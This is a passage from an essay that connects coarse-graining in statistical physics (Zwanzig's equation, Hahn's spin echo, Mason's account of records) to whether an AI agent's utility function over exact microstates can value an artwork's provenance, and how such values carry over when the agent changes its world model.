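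Two further steps turn this into the kind of equation physicists use for diffusion or radioactive decay. They first assume that ρ_ir(0) = 0, which removes the first term. They then make the Markov approximation, which has two requirements. G(t′) must fall to practically zero within some short relaxation time τ, so that only recent history counts. The relevant density must also change very little during τ, so that ρ_r(t − t′) is practically the same as ρ_r(t) for every t′ that still counts. The past values in the integral can then give way to the present value, and what remains is

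∂ρ_r(t)/∂t ≈ D ρ_r(t), where D = ∫₀^∞ G(t′) dt′.

Robertson calls this a master equation. It contains no history, and it is irreversible.

The approximation fails for the pendulum because with a single hidden variable the memory never fades. It can work when there are very many hidden variables, because their contributions soon get out of phase and cancel. In a room full of air, for instance, each molecule collides billions of times a second, while a smell takes minutes to spread. Even then, the approximation eventually fails. Robertson points out that a closed system of the usual kind eventually returns close to its starting state, which a master equation cannot reproduce.

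Each step removes a different part of the past. Suppose a physicist starts the equation today for the original canvas and again for the replica, using a projection P that gives both the same relevant density. Any difference between their histories can then enter the exact equation only through ρ_ir(0), so in principle the canvases' origins could still affect what the physicist later observes. Setting ρ_ir(0) to zero for both makes the two calculations identical. The Markov approximation then removes the history that the relevant variables build up from today onwards. In terms of the previous section's three-bit world, the physicist has kept x and thrown away y and z.

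Before the approximation in Zwanzig's equation, the present value of ρ_r is not enough for a forecast, so two pasts that lead to the same value may belong to different predictive states. After the approximation, the present value is enough, and all pasts that lead to it belong to the same predictive state. A master equation works well when the system comes close to behaving this way.

All of this happens in the model, not in the canvas or the air. Robertson stresses that the projection is never part of a closed system's exact dynamics. Gibbs compared the density to a drop of ink that spreads through a glass of water in finer and finer threads. Averaging the density over boxes is like replacing the threads with an even tint. The entropy of the averaged density can rise even though that of the exact density stays constant.

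### A reversible world that looks random

Ebtekar (2021), in *Information dynamics and the arrow of time*, builds model worlds in which all of this can be proved exactly. The simplest has a walker on a number line and an endless row of four-sided dice, all rolled in advance. At each step the walker uses the next die. A 0 moves the walker one place left, a 3 moves it one place right, and a 1 or 2 leaves it in place. The whole row then shifts by one, which brings the next unused die into position and carries the used die away on the other side.

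These rules are deterministic and reversible. Shifting the row back and undoing the move shown on the last used die runs the world backwards. But someone who sees only the walker sees a random walk, with a probability of 1/4 for each direction and 1/2 for staying put. The walk is memoryless because the unused dice are independent of everything that has happened so far.

Suppose one walker starts at 5 and uses the dice 3, 0, 3, 1, while another starts at 7 and uses 0, 2, 1, 1. The first visits 6, 5, 6 and 6. The second moves to 6 and stays there. Both are now at 6 and their unused dice are fair, so their futures have the same probabilities and their pasts belong to the same predictive state. But their used dice differ, and anyone who could read those dice could trace each walker back to its starting point. The walker's position is the macrostate, and the used dice are the microscopic encoding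 of its past.

The dice stand for the digits of a continuous quantity. Ebtekar bases the model on the baker's map, which stretches a square in one direction, squeezes it by the same factor in the other, then cuts and restacks the pieces. Area stays the same, as volume does in Liouville's theorem. If a point's two coordinates are written as digits, each step brings one digit of the first coordinate to the front, where it affects the walker. The step also moves a used digit into the second coordinate, and later steps push it further down. The walker's behavior looks random because it depends on digits that were once too fine to see. Information about the past moves into digits that gradually become too fine to see.

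A Markov chain is a random process in which only the present state affects the odds of the next one. Ebtekar proves that every Markov chain with fixed transition probabilities is the coarse part of some deterministic world of this kind, and that for a large class of chains the world can be reversible. The dice don't have to start out fair and independent. With any initial probability distribution that has a density, the coarse behavior approaches a memoryless process over time, and it can do so long before the world reaches equilibrium.

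Ebtekar concedes that in the actual world a microscopic theory appears to have some predictive power that the coarse one lacks. According to a later paper, *Foundations of algorithmic thermodynamics* (2023), results of this kind have been proven only for variants of the multibaker map, a chain of baker's maps much like the walker's world. The paper presents them as highly suggestive for realistic systems, where one would still have to show that memoryless behavior sets in much faster than equilibrium.

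Ebtekar then extends the model to cellular automata, in which space consists of cells and each cell interacts only with its neighbors. In the coarse view, while two systems do not interact, the mutual information between them (how much each reveals about the other) can fall but cannot rise. Ebtekar calls this the Memory Law. Once a clerk has entered the canvas in the stock book and closed it, the entry and the canvas can become less informative about each other as ink fades and varnish darkens, but they cannot become more informative without a new interaction. In Ebtekar's own example, after the fragments of a broken vase come to rest, the coarse description no longer shows that they began to fall at the same moment.

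Ebtekar also imagines replacing all the microscopic details of the present with fresh random ones, while leaving every coarse fact as it is. In the walker's world, this means rerolling the dice on both sides. The walker would then take a different path, but the probabilities would be exactly the same as before, so nobody watching the coarse variables could tell the difference. If the altered world were run backwards, however, a shattered vase would not become whole, a fried egg would not become raw, and the two walkers at 6 would return to 5 and 7 only by luck. The planets would still roughly retrace their orbits, because their present positions and velocities determine their past ones. A model that leaves out the used dice makes the same forecasts before and after the reroll, even though the reroll destroys the encoding of the past.

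## Is "artifact" the right word for what coarse-graining does?

Michael Redhead, a philosopher of physics, called coarse-graining "one of the most deceitful artifices I have ever come across in theoretical physics". Robertson finds two objections in this and similar complaints. Both concern the irreversibility of coarse equations, but they also matter for provenance. If coarse-graining makes a gas look irreversible only by falsifying the physics, a model that merges the original canvas with its replica may falsify the physics too.

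According to the illusion objection, averaging distorts the true probability density. Each round of averaging raises the entropy a little, and the critics conclude that the rise comes only from the averaging, not from the gas. According to the anthropocentrism objection, the irreversibility depends on people, because no law of physics fixes the size of the boxes that Gibbs averaged over. The philosopher Adolf Grünbaum argued that the size people choose determines whether the entropy changes and in which direction.

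Robertson traces both objections to a common defense of coarse-graining. According to this defense, instruments are too imprecise to distinguish the exact density from the averaged one, so replacing one with the other does no harm. This makes irreversibility look like an illusion. As Robertson explains in *Time, and Time Again (in Thermal Physics)*, if poor measurement were the reason for coarse-graining, we would expect the irreversibility to vanish as instruments improved. Someone with a good enough microscope would see Gibbs's threads of ink where everyone else sees an even tint. The defense also assumes that nobody can tell the two densities apart, and an experiment from 1950 casts doubt on that.

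### Hahn's spin echo

In *Spin Echoes*, Hahn (1950) studied liquids such as glycerine, whose hydrogen nuclei (protons) behave like tiny spinning magnets. The experiment can be described in five steps.

1. In a strong, steady magnetic field, slightly more protons point along the field than against it, which gives the sample a net magnetization.
2. A short radio pulse tips this magnetization through 90 degrees, so that it points across the field. It then circles the field's direction about 30 million times a second and induces a voltage in a coil around the sample.
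3. The field is a little stronger in some parts of the sample than in others, so some spins circle faster. They fan out until they point in every direction across the field. Their effects cancel, and the signal dies away.
4. After a time τ, a second pulse flips the whole fan over like a pancake. A spin that was 70 degrees ahead of the average is now 70 degrees behind it, and one that was 40 degrees behind is now 40 degrees ahead.
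5. Each spin carries on at its old speed. During the next interval τ the fast spin gains 70 degrees again and the slow one loses 40, so both draw level with the average at the same moment. So do all the others, and the signal returns.

The algebra is short. Suppose a spin gains an angle ωt on the average in time t, where ω varies from spin to spin. At time τ it is at ωτ, and the pulse moves it to −ωτ. At any later time t its angle is

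−ωτ + ω(t − τ) = ω(t − 2τ),

which is zero at t = 2τ, whatever the value of ω. In one of Hahn's photographs the pulses are half a millisecond apart, so the echo appears a millisecond after the first pulse. (Hahn's original model used two identical pulses. A second pulse that turns the spins through 180 degrees, as described here, gives the largest echo.)

In *Free Nuclear Induction*, Hahn compares the spins to runners who set off around a track at different speeds. At a gunshot they all turn around and reach the starting line together. The second pulse changes the spins' positions, not their direction of travel, but the result is the same. Hahn writes that even when the signal has gone, the position of each group of spins is "determined by its past history". The echo is weaker after a longer wait because some protons exchange energy with their neighbors or drift into a part of the sample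 where the field is different, much as some runners tire or drop out.

Suppose a laboratory has two samples, neither of which gives a signal. In one, the spins all pointed the same way half a millisecond ago. In the other, they have pointed in random directions all along. A model that contains only the magnetization can't distinguish the two samples, just as a coarse model of the gallery can't distinguish the two canvases. But a radio pulse can, because only the first sample produces an echo.

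According to Lavis (2004), in *The Spin-Echo System Reconsidered*, the physicist John Blatt was the first to use this result to argue against coarse-graining, in 1959. Blatt took coarse-graining to depend on the claim that fine-grained measurements are impracticable, but an ordinary experimenter had made one. *A Field Guide to Recent Work on the Foundations of Statistical Mechanics* (2008) puts the argument in terms of equilibrium. If the spins had reached true equilibrium by time τ, the second pulse could not have realigned them. The echo shows that it did, so they had reached equilibrium only in the coarse description.

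Ridderbos and Redhead reached the same verdict with a mathematical model of the experiment in *The Spin-Echo Experiments and the Second Law of Thermodynamics* (1998). As the spins fan out, the coarse-grained density approaches uniformity, and a uniform density implies that no echo will follow. The coarse description leaves out correlations that the spins' motion created and that the echo depends on. They concluded that something physical must suppress such correlations in ordinary systems, and that only disturbances from the environment could do so.

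### Robertson's defense

Robertson abandons the appeal to limited precision and argues that it was always a poor defense. Choosing variables to match one's instruments does not guarantee a useful theory, because the quantities people can measure may not obey any law that leaves out the ones they can't. Physicists also don't choose variables this way. They derive diffusion equations without checking the resolution of a microscope, and better microscopes would probably not change their choice. Lavis also rejects Blatt's argument, arguing that coarse-graining separates a large scale from a small one and has nothing to do with an inability to measure.

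Robertson argues that coarse-graining is legitimate because it omits detail without distorting what it describes. By contrast, a physicist who treats a rough slope as frictionless describes it falsely, and putting the friction back improves the description. Gibbs's averaged density is correct as far as it goes, and restoring the detail inside each box would replace the coarse equation with the exact one, not improve it.

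Someone still has to choose what to omit. Robertson considers the center of mass of everyone in Cambridge. It is a valid coarse variable but of little use, because the only way to forecast it is to follow every resident and average again. In the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a simple rule, a pattern called a glider crosses the grid at a quarter of the maximum possible speed. No cell moves, but anyone who knows the glider's speed can often predict where it will be without consulting the cells. Robertson calls a law autonomous if it refers only to the coarse variables, as the glider's does. A master equation derived from Zwanzig's equation is autonomous too. People can pick any projection, but only some lead to an autonomous law, and which ones do depends on the system.

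Robertson also gives a condition for when the coarse law can be trusted. Let U be the exact evolution over a short time and P the projection that discards the irrelevant details. One can evolve a density ρ exactly for n steps and coarse-grain once at the end, or coarse-grain after every step. The two procedures must agree:

PUⁿρ = (PU)ⁿρ.

Robertson, following Wallace, calls a density that meets this condition forwards-compatible. Like Ellis's condition for a reliable coarse model, forwards-compatibility requires that the discarded details do not later affect the remaining variables.

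The condition answers the illusion objection. If both procedures give the same result, the coarse entropy rises even when we follow the exact dynamics throughout and coarse-grain only once, at the moment of interest, so repeated averaging cannot be causing the rise.

The spin echo fails the condition, as an example with four spins shows. All four start out pointing north. In time τ they turn through 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, so they point north, east, south and west, and the total magnetization is 0. In the exact calculation, the second pulse and another interval τ bring all four back to north, and the magnetization is 4. Coarse-graining at time τ keeps the fact that one spin points each way but discards which spin it is. The four speeds can then be matched with the four directions in 24 ways. Only one of these brings every spin back to north, and the average magnetization over all 24 is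 0.

Entropy shows the same split. In Lavis's simulation of 500 spins, the entropy calculated afresh from the exact state at each moment rises as the spins fan out and falls as they realign. If we instead coarse-grained repeatedly, continuing each time from the averaged density, the entropy would never fall.

Robertson concludes that nobody should have expected coarse-graining to work for the spin echo, and that Blatt, Ridderbos and Redhead were wrong to reject the whole method because of it. This is convincing, but it leaves two things unexplained. One is why systems like the spin echo are the exception. Robertson says only that "nature is kind", although it helps if the initial density is simple. The other is the direction of time. The same coarse-graining procedure run backwards would make entropy increase toward the past, contrary to all experience, and Robertson concedes that physicists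 put the direction in by hand when they choose the forward version.

### Which variables, and for whom?

The echo also looks less paradoxical with a better choice of variables. Anastopoulos and Savvidou (2010), in *Consistent thermodynamics for spin echoes*, calculate the entropy with macrostates that include each molecule's position as well as its spin direction. This entropy stays constant while the spins fan out, during the pulse, and while they realign. It increases only through dissipation, which also weakens the echo. *Information in statistical physics* points out that a model of the magnetization alone omits the correlation between each spin's direction and the strength of its local field. Jeener (2023), in *More on the demons of thermodynamics*, uses this point to criticize a later article in which Robertson described the spins as having "become disordered". Jeener replies that they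 never did, because each spin's phase remained tied to its local field. The experiment therefore counts against the coarse-graining that keeps only the magnetization, but not against others.

Whether a set of variables is good enough can depend on what someone is going to do. Without the second pulse in the four-spin example, both calculations give a magnetization of zero at time 2τ, so the coarse description is adequate for the same spins on which it failed before. Likewise, a predictive model can merge the laboratory's two samples if it covers only undisturbed spins, but not if it also covers their response to radio pulses.

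Some dependence on the agent remains. *Thermodynamics with and without irreversibility* (Wallace 2023) treats thermodynamics as a theory of what an agent can do to a system from outside, with a coarse-graining that represents how finely the agent can control it. On this account, the principle that entropy never decreases holds only relative to a coarse-graining, and an agent with finer control can violate it. Robertson similarly allows that the second law might not seem an obvious regularity to Maxwell's demon, an imaginary being that handles gas molecules one at a time. But an agent's degree of control is a physical fact. Whether an experimenter can produce an echo depends on whether they have a radio transmitter or only a coil, not on what they believe about the spins.

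### Does the microstate record the past?

Under the definition of a record in Mason's *A Non-Idealised Account of Records*, the world's microstate does not record most of what has happened.

Mason starts from Albert's account, in which reading a record means comparing an object's present state with an earlier "ready state". Someone who knows that a billiard ball was rolling ten seconds ago, and now finds it at rest, can infer that something hit it. This works if nothing else has affected the ball. But most objects interact with many things, and a trace is informative only if the effect of one event stands out from the effects of the others. *Noisy Records*, a later version of Mason's paper, therefore defines a record as a pattern in the world that has a robust correlation with some aspect of the past. A correlation is robust if it isn't hidden or destroyed by noise, the many small changes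 unrelated to that aspect of the past.

The usual way to make a correlation robust is redundancy. One dent in a patch of mud could have any cause, but hundreds of dents in the outline of a foot show that someone walked there, and a heel or a few toes would be enough. Computers store extra copies for the same reason. Suppose noise flips each stored bit with probability 0.1. A single bit is then wrong 10% of the time. If the computer stores 000 or 111 instead and goes by the majority, the answer is wrong only when at least two bits flip:

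3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028, or 2.8%.

A mixed string such as 001 also reveals that an error has occurred, which a single bit can never do.

Mason applies this test to a memory device that physicists have discussed for decades, a single gas molecule trapped in the left or right half of a box. Even when the molecule is in the correct half, nobody can tell whether the event being recorded put it there or thermal noise did. Mason concludes that the device is no record at all, rather than a faulty one.

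The three-bit world from earlier also fails the test. Its present state (x y z) encodes whether the canvas is the original, because h = y + z. But all eight present states are possible, so none can signal an error. If noise flips the last bit of 000, a state with the original, the result is 001, a valid state with the replica. If one bit were instead stored as three copies, only two of the eight strings would be valid, and the other six would reveal an error. Reversible laws keep the two histories distinct, but they don't guarantee that the resulting presents differ in enough places for the distinction to survive noise.

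By Mason's definition, the microstate encodes the past, but most of that encoding is not a record. *Noisy Records* argues that the precise microscopic state is always vulnerable to noise, so a record must be a pattern that doesn't depend on such detail, and that describing it requires some form of coarse-graining. The date in the gallery's stock book is such a pattern, because it consists of an enormous number of ink molecules and stays legible if some of them move. A good coarse description of the gallery could leave out almost all of the encoding of the canvas's past and still include the date, which is the only part anyone can read.

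The fanned-out spins are harder to classify, but it seems fair to call them a short-lived record of their earlier alignment, since Mason allows that some records are fleeting. Although they give no signal, which suggests a mere encoding, the relation between direction and local field holds for a vast number of protons. Losing some of them only weakens the echo, and one pulse is enough to read the record from a small sample. Hahn reports that in liquids this relation lasts from a fraction of a millisecond to several seconds. Once the spins' interactions with their neighbors have destroyed it, Hahn's two pulses recover nothing and only the encoding is left, though later experiments have undone some of those interactions too.

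### Two senses of "artifact"

The loss of provenance is an artifact of coarse-graining in the sense that, under reversible laws, a finer description would distinguish the cases. Concluding from the model that there is no fact about which canvas dates from 1890 would be the mistake that Redhead and the other critics feared.

In another sense it is not an artifact. Suppose a conservator has a law that accurately predicts how fast varnish yellows from its composition, the light, the temperature and the humidity. The two canvases match in all of these, so the law gives the same forecast for both. If a new microscope then reveals which one is the original, nobody who uses the law has a reason to change the forecast. The canvas's origin makes no difference at that level of description because of how varnish behaves, whatever observers are able to detect. But a collector who wants the canvas that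 the painter touched is asking about its origin, which the law does not cover.

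## Could a utility function be about the exact physical state?

The agent in the gallery could not want the original back, because its model had no state in which the original was missing. Suppose a designer gives it a finer model, in which each state is an exact physical state of the whole world. Under reversible laws, worlds with different histories are in different physical states, so a utility function over this model can score them differently.

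### Building the function

The designer starts with a function V that scores complete histories. V gives 100 to a history in which the museum's canvas is the one that the painter finished in 1890, and 20 to a history in which it is the workshop's replica. As before, U is the evolution map, here for one short step of time. Running it backwards from the present microstate w gives the history of w,

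h(w) = (…, U⁻³w, U⁻²w, U⁻¹w, w).

The utility function, written with a small u to keep it apart from the map, is

u(w) = V(h(w)).

Its only input is the present state, yet it gives the original a higher score than the replica.

If two histories ended in the same state w, and V gave 100 to one and 20 to the other, u(w) would have to equal both numbers, which is impossible for a function. Reversible laws never merge histories in this way, but other laws can. A reader of *Causal Reference*, a 2012 essay by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, brought up the Game of Life, where different pasts can lead to the same present, and asked whether there would be any fact about which past had happened. Even if there is, no u exists in that world for a V that scores merging pasts differently. An agent there could still value histories directly, using V.

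In the three-bit world, where x is the canvas, y the heat in the walls and z the light that has left the building, the construction gives

u = 100 if y = z, and u = 20 if y ≠ z.

The canvas itself does not appear in the formula. A utility function that favors the original can depend entirely on the surroundings.

### What the construction costs

In the real world, "the surroundings" means everything that has interacted with the canvas, and everything that has interacted with those things since. Caspar Oesterheld's *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models* (2015) runs into the same difficulty. It defines a measure of total welfare on the physical states of cellular automata, using Bayes' theorem to infer a physical structure's preferences. Oesterheld concludes that applying the measure to the real world would require complete particle-level information and a translation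 into the actual laws of physics. Constructing u requires the same information, even though it doesn't involve inferring preferences.

The function can also jump between states that are almost the same. Flip the last bit of 000 in the three-bit world, and u falls from 100 to 20. Ebtekar's walker shows how this works with a continuous quantity. The used dice are the digits of a coordinate q between 0 and 1, written in base 4 with the latest die first:

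q = 0.d₁d₂d₃…

Let V be 100 if the die used ten steps ago was a 3, and 20 otherwise. Then u depends only on the digit d₁₀. The line from 0 to 1 divides into 4¹⁰ (about a million) strips. On every fourth strip u is 100, and on the rest it is 20. Changing d₁₀ from 3 to 2 moves q by about a millionth and lowers u by 80. For an event eleven steps back, the strips are a quarter as wide.

Physicists meet the same pattern when they predict the future. *Chaos, Fractals and Inflation* (1995) studies a cosmological model with three possible outcomes, in which the regions of starting states that lead to each outcome are intricately mixed. It describes the mixing by the "final state sensitivity", the fraction of starting states whose outcome is uncertain if each state is known with an error of size δ. The corresponding fraction for the walker is about 4¹⁰δ when δ is small, so someone who knows q to within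 one ten-millionth would be unsure of u for about a tenth of all values of q. It is much harder to work out how precisely an investigator would have to know the state of a real gallery.

The walker's u is computable despite these jumps. In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020), the AI researcher Abram Demski argues against the view that utility is a computable function of the universe's physical configuration. He points out that computability implies a kind of continuity, since a program reads only finitely many digits before it stops, and the digits it hasn't read can't affect the answer. The walker's u meets this condition because a program given the digits of q only has to look up the tenth.

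A value that concerns an unlimited stretch of time may not be computable. In Demski's example, an agent gets 10 for pressing a button on any day and −10 for never pressing it. A program that searches an endless list of days for the first press will never stop if there isn't one. In a world with an infinite past, a value about whether any die had ever shown a 3 would have the same problem, but a value about a canvas from 1890 would not, because it concerns a finite period.

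Because the laws are part of its definition, u is also tied to one physical theory. De Blanc gives the example of an agent that learned classical physics and has a utility function that depends on temperature, and therefore on the movement of atoms. De Blanc notes that atoms are not clearly defined objects in a quantum worldview, so the agent's utility function has to be translated into the new theory, which is a separate problem.

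Quantum theory also undermines the phrase "the history of w". Hartle argues that retrodiction requires the initial state and, even then, gives no unique past. If we find Schrödinger's cat alive, we can infer, with a probability near 1, that the atom that would have triggered its death did not decay. If we ask about a different set of alternatives, we can infer with probability 1 that the cat was earlier in a superposition of alive and dead. Each set of alternatives has consistent probabilities, but no single consistent set contains both pasts. V would therefore have to specify which alternatives make up a history, such as canvases in definite places rather than superpositions of them.

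The AI researcher Richard Ngo identified a different drawback in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019). Ngo argues that some goals concern whole histories. For example, an author may want to write a book that at least one person reads every year for a thousand years, and in any given year there may be no record of whether anyone read it the year before. In a footnote, Ngo considers the reply that, under reversible laws, the current state of the universe does contain this information. Ngo sets the reply aside, partly because predictions about advanced AI shouldn't depend on such low-level physics, and partly because, if the reply works, preferences over states have all the problems of preferences over histories.

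The main problem with utility functions on microstates is that they are compatible with any behavior. Suppose an agent pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley and $50 to return to San Francisco. If being in San Francisco is a single state, the agent has paid $150 to end up in the state it started in. But the microstate is different after the trip, if only because the agent is older and remembers traveling, so there is always some utility function that ranks the later state higher. Knowing that an agent has a utility function on microstates therefore tells us nothing about what it will do unless we also know which function it is.

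### Acting without reading the microstate

An agent can use u without knowing the microstate, because it needs only probabilities. Suppose an old invoice and a label on the frame make the museum's agent 90% confident that its canvas is the original. A dealer offers to exchange a known replica and a payment, measured in the same units as u, for the museum's canvas. The canvases match so well that, apart from the payment, every coarse prediction is the same whether the agent accepts or refuses, including what visitors will see and how the varnish will yellow. Whatever the agent decides, the dealer will afterward erase every readable trace of the offer, including the agent's memory of it.

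Many microstates are possible after each act, but u takes only two values, so the sum over all of them has just two terms. If the agent keeps its canvas, the expected utility is

0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 20 = 92.

If it swaps, it has a replica for certain, which is worth 20. The agent therefore refuses any payment below 72. With a credence p that the canvas is the original, the threshold is

100p + 20(1 − p) − 20 = 80p.

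An agent whose utility depended only on the coarse facts would accept any payment, however small. So would an agent that cared only about its own later beliefs, since it will have the same beliefs about its canvas either way. An agent that cares about the exact physical state behaves differently from both now, even though none of them will later observe any difference between the canvases.

Better evidence still has a value. Suppose the payment is 50. Keeping the canvas is worth 92 and swapping is worth 20 + 50 = 70, so the agent declines. If it could first find out for certain which canvas it has, it would keep an original and trade away a replica, for an expected

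0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × (20 + 50) = 97.

It should pay up to 5 for the answer, and can decide sensibly without it.

The agent never runs the laws backwards. Keeping and swapping both lie in its future, so it extends its picture of the past forwards under each act and applies V to the result. Backward recovery could help only with events before its own knowledge begins, such as what stood on the painter's easel in 1890, and even for those, a probability based on an invoice is enough. An agent that had watched the painter finish the canvas and had kept it in sight ever since would not need to infer the painting's past from its present state.

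The AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy gives a general form of this argument in *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* (2019). In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect numerical rewards. Let the reward r(s) depend on a state s that the agent cannot see, and replace it with its expected value given everything the agent has observed:

r̂ = E[r(s) | observations so far].

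A policy is a rule for choosing acts, and every policy has the same expected total under r̂ as under r. The 92 in the gallery is a value of r̂.

The replacement hides what the agent loses through ignorance. Kosoy measures this loss by regret, the gap between the agent's expected utility and that of an agent who knew the true environment from the start. With a payment of 50, the regret is 97 − 92 = 5. If we score both agents by r̂, the informed agent must also value keeping the canvas at 92, so the regret disappears.

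Learning such a value is harder than acting on it. *Beyond Optimism* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) describes a corridor with a small coin near the agent at one end and a large coin at the other. The agent receives the reward for any coin it collects, but it sees the reward only if it has first pushed a button, which carries a penalty. The best policy is to take the large coin without pushing the button, but the agent has to push it at some point to discover this. An optimistic agent, which assumes that every untested coin is valuable, keeps taking the nearer one because it never sees a reward that would correct the assumption.

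Even exploration is useless when no reward is ever observable. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) classes this case as "hopeless" because the agent cannot rule out any policy as optimal. According to *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025), a single permanently hidden reward removes the guarantee that an agent will find the best policy. Its fallback is the policy that would be best if every hidden reward had its lowest possible value. Under this rule, the agent would value keeping the museum's canvas at 20 and would sell it for any payment. So an agent can value provenance where no records survive only if it gets V from its designer or from cases where records did survive.

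### Is a value with no observable consequence empty?

*This Territory Does Not Exist*, an essay from 2020, argues that a belief is meaningless if it doesn't constrain what anyone expects to experience. If so, the claim that a canvas dates from 1890 loses its meaning once every record is gone, and the agent turned down 72 units for nothing.

Yudkowsky's *Belief in the Implied Invisible* (2008) opposes this view with the example of a photon sent into the empty space between clusters of galaxies. Because the expansion of the universe is accelerating, the photon will eventually be unable to ever affect the sender again, even in principle. The known laws of physics give no reason to think it stops existing at that point, and its disappearance would require an additional law.

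Yudkowsky explains why the additional law is what makes the theory more complex. One way to make Occam's razor precise is to measure a theory by the length of the message needed to state it, with each extra bit halving its prior probability. More galaxies or photons obeying the same equations don't lengthen that message, but a rule that makes photons vanish does. Someone who accepts the laws because of experiments is therefore committed to believing that the photon still exists, as part of the "implied invisible". Believing that something swallowed this particular photon on its way would be belief in the "additional invisible", which needs separate support.

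Under reversible laws, the difference between a world with the original and a world with the replica belongs to the implied invisible, meaning things we can't observe but that the laws of physics imply. It therefore requires no addition to physics, whereas a bare label on each atom would.

The comparison is imperfect. Someone who remembers sending the photon can infer from the laws that it still exists. If a canvas has no records, an agent can infer from the laws that the canvas's origin affects the present state, but not what that origin was. The agent is more like someone who knows that a photon left in one of two directions but has forgotten which. That person can be sure the photon exists but must still divide their credence between the two directions.

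Whether something exists beyond our reach can matter to our decisions even if it makes no difference to what we will experience. In Yudkowsky's example, a spaceship is about to leave for a region so distant that its colonists will never be able to send a message back. Whether the launch is worth the effort depends on whether they will live there happily or vanish on the way. A reader replied to Yudkowsky that there is nothing to argue about with someone who denies that anything exists beyond their reach, because that person will expect exactly the same experiences. But the disagreement affects whether to launch the ship. Another reader imagined a sealed box that tortures a person for fifty years and then destroys all the evidence. The torture is a reason not to build the box, whatever the builder will be able to observe afterwards.

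A case from the comments on the verificationist essay is closer to the canvas because it concerns the past. A person rolls a die, sees a six and then erases the memory. It would be strange if the sentence "it was a six" had been true but became meaningless once the person forgot. A committed verificationist could accept this, but would then have to call statements about most past events meaningless too.

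Kosoy's more careful version of the objection is that if no experiment could ever reveal whether a reward was 0 or 1, valuing it is like caring about a Flying Spaghetti Monster whose existence makes no difference to how the world behaves. Kosoy proposes assigning rewards only to states that an agent could distinguish through some course of action, and proves that for each such reward function some experiment gives an unbiased estimate. A related class of rewards can be estimated only by an agent that remembers everything it has observed, such as someone who watched the canvas being painted and remembers it all.

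A canvas without readable records fails both tests, but its two possible histories differ physically, unlike the worlds with and without the monster. Kosoy also gives a reason to allow some unobservable rewards. A robot bodyguard may have to block a bullet with its own body, and if this destroys it, it will never observe whether the person it protected escaped. Rewards for what happens after its destruction would give it a reason to block the bullet, but the guarantees about learning would no longer hold. The objection is therefore stronger against learning a value from feedback than against having one.

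*The Fabric of Real Things* (Yudkowsky, 2012) argues that a thought can be about something no experience will confirm, because reference follows causal links, either backwards or forwards. The claim that particles in the center of the Sun briefly formed a chocolate cake on March 22, 2003 is untestable, but we know what it is about and that it is false. *Causal Reference* adds a case where reference fails. Suppose that every sneeze sets hidden variable A to its first value and hidden variable B to its second, and that neither variable ever affects anyone. A person who speculates about "the variable that records my sneezes" cannot mean A rather than B. Light from the canvas, however, reaches the curator's eye, and the canvas travelled to the museum wall from a particular easel. "The easel this canvas came from" therefore has a definite referent, even if the curator never finds out which easel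 it was.

### The concept has only moved into V

A critic could grant all of this and still object that u explains nothing, because the designer must already know what makes a canvas the original before writing V. The history h(w) gives the path of every particle in the world, but it doesn't identify which particles make up a canvas or a painter. The designer has to write V so that it identifies a painter, tracks one piece of linen for more than a century, and handles the case where a restorer repainted a third of the sky in 1950. Demski points out more generally that a utility function defined on basic physical stuff must contain its own detectors for things like beauty or consciousness. Running the laws backwards provides the input for such a detector, but the designer still has to build the detector.

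Demski prefers to start from events that an agent can think about, without assuming any complete description of the world. In this approach, which comes from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker, events have a desirability D. For two events A and B that cannot both happen,

D(A or B) = [Pr(A) D(A) + Pr(B) D(B)] / [Pr(A) + Pr(B)].

Let A be "I keep the canvas and it is the original" and B "I keep the canvas and it is the replica". With values of 100 and 20 and the probabilities from before, the formula again gives 92, and the agent can refuse the dealer without a utility function on microstates. But the critic's complaint still applies. One objection, in a review published with Demski's essay, is that a complete solution would have to explain what language the agent uses to state its events. For the canvas, that language would have to include the concept of an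 original.

The construction shows that an agent can value an object's origin even if its utility function takes only the present state as input, because under reversible laws different histories lead to different present states. The construction does not determine which of the countless functions of history the designer should choose.

Tegmark (2014) argues in *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* that, quantum effects aside, a truly well-defined goal would specify how all the particles in the universe should be arranged at the end of time. A function that measured goodness would have to assign a value to each of more than a googolplex of arrangements. Tegmark adds that goals expressed in purely physical quantities would stay well defined as an agent grew more intelligent, but that we have no reason to expect any of them to be desirable. Likewise, u can be well defined without being desirable.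 A designer could let V give 100 to every history in which the canvas absorbed an even number of photons in 1890, and 20 to every other. In a classical world with countable photons, the resulting utility function would be just as well defined as the one that favors the painter's canvas.

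## Would a value about origin survive a change of world model?

The museum's agent could refuse the dealer because its world model had a variable for the canvas's origin. But an agent that learns may replace its model, and its utility function then has to be carried over to the new one. De Blanc proposes a method for models with finitely many hidden states. At each step the agent acts, the world moves to a new hidden state, and the agent gets a sensor reading. The matrix Tˣ contains the probability of each new state given the previous state and the act x, and the matrix A contains the probability of each reading given the new state. Subscripts 0 and 1 mark the old and new models.

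The method looks for a map φ from new states to old ones. The map can be uncertain, so for each new state j it gives a probability φ(i | j) to every old state i. The value of a new state is the average value of the old states it might correspond to:

u₁(j) = Σᵢ φ(i | j) u₀(i).

De Blanc chooses φ by matching predictions, together with a second map ψ that goes from old states to new ones. Each model should be able to stand in for the other. To forecast with the old model, the agent translates a new state into an old one, applies the old transition and translates the result back. The maps should therefore satisfy, as nearly as possible,

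ψT₀ˣφ ≈ T₁ˣ, φT₁ˣψ ≈ T₀ˣ, A₀φ ≈ A₁ and A₁ψ ≈ A₀.

A program measures each mismatch by its Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average number of extra bits needed to describe outcomes using the wrong probabilities. It then adjusts φ and ψ in small steps to reduce the total divergence.

De Blanc tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right end. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five positions. In the best of ten runs, φ matched each end of the new corridor with the same end of the old one, and split the middle position about equally between the two old inner positions. The translated utility was 1 at the right end and 0 everywhere else, as most people would expect.

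### Two canvases with the same predictions

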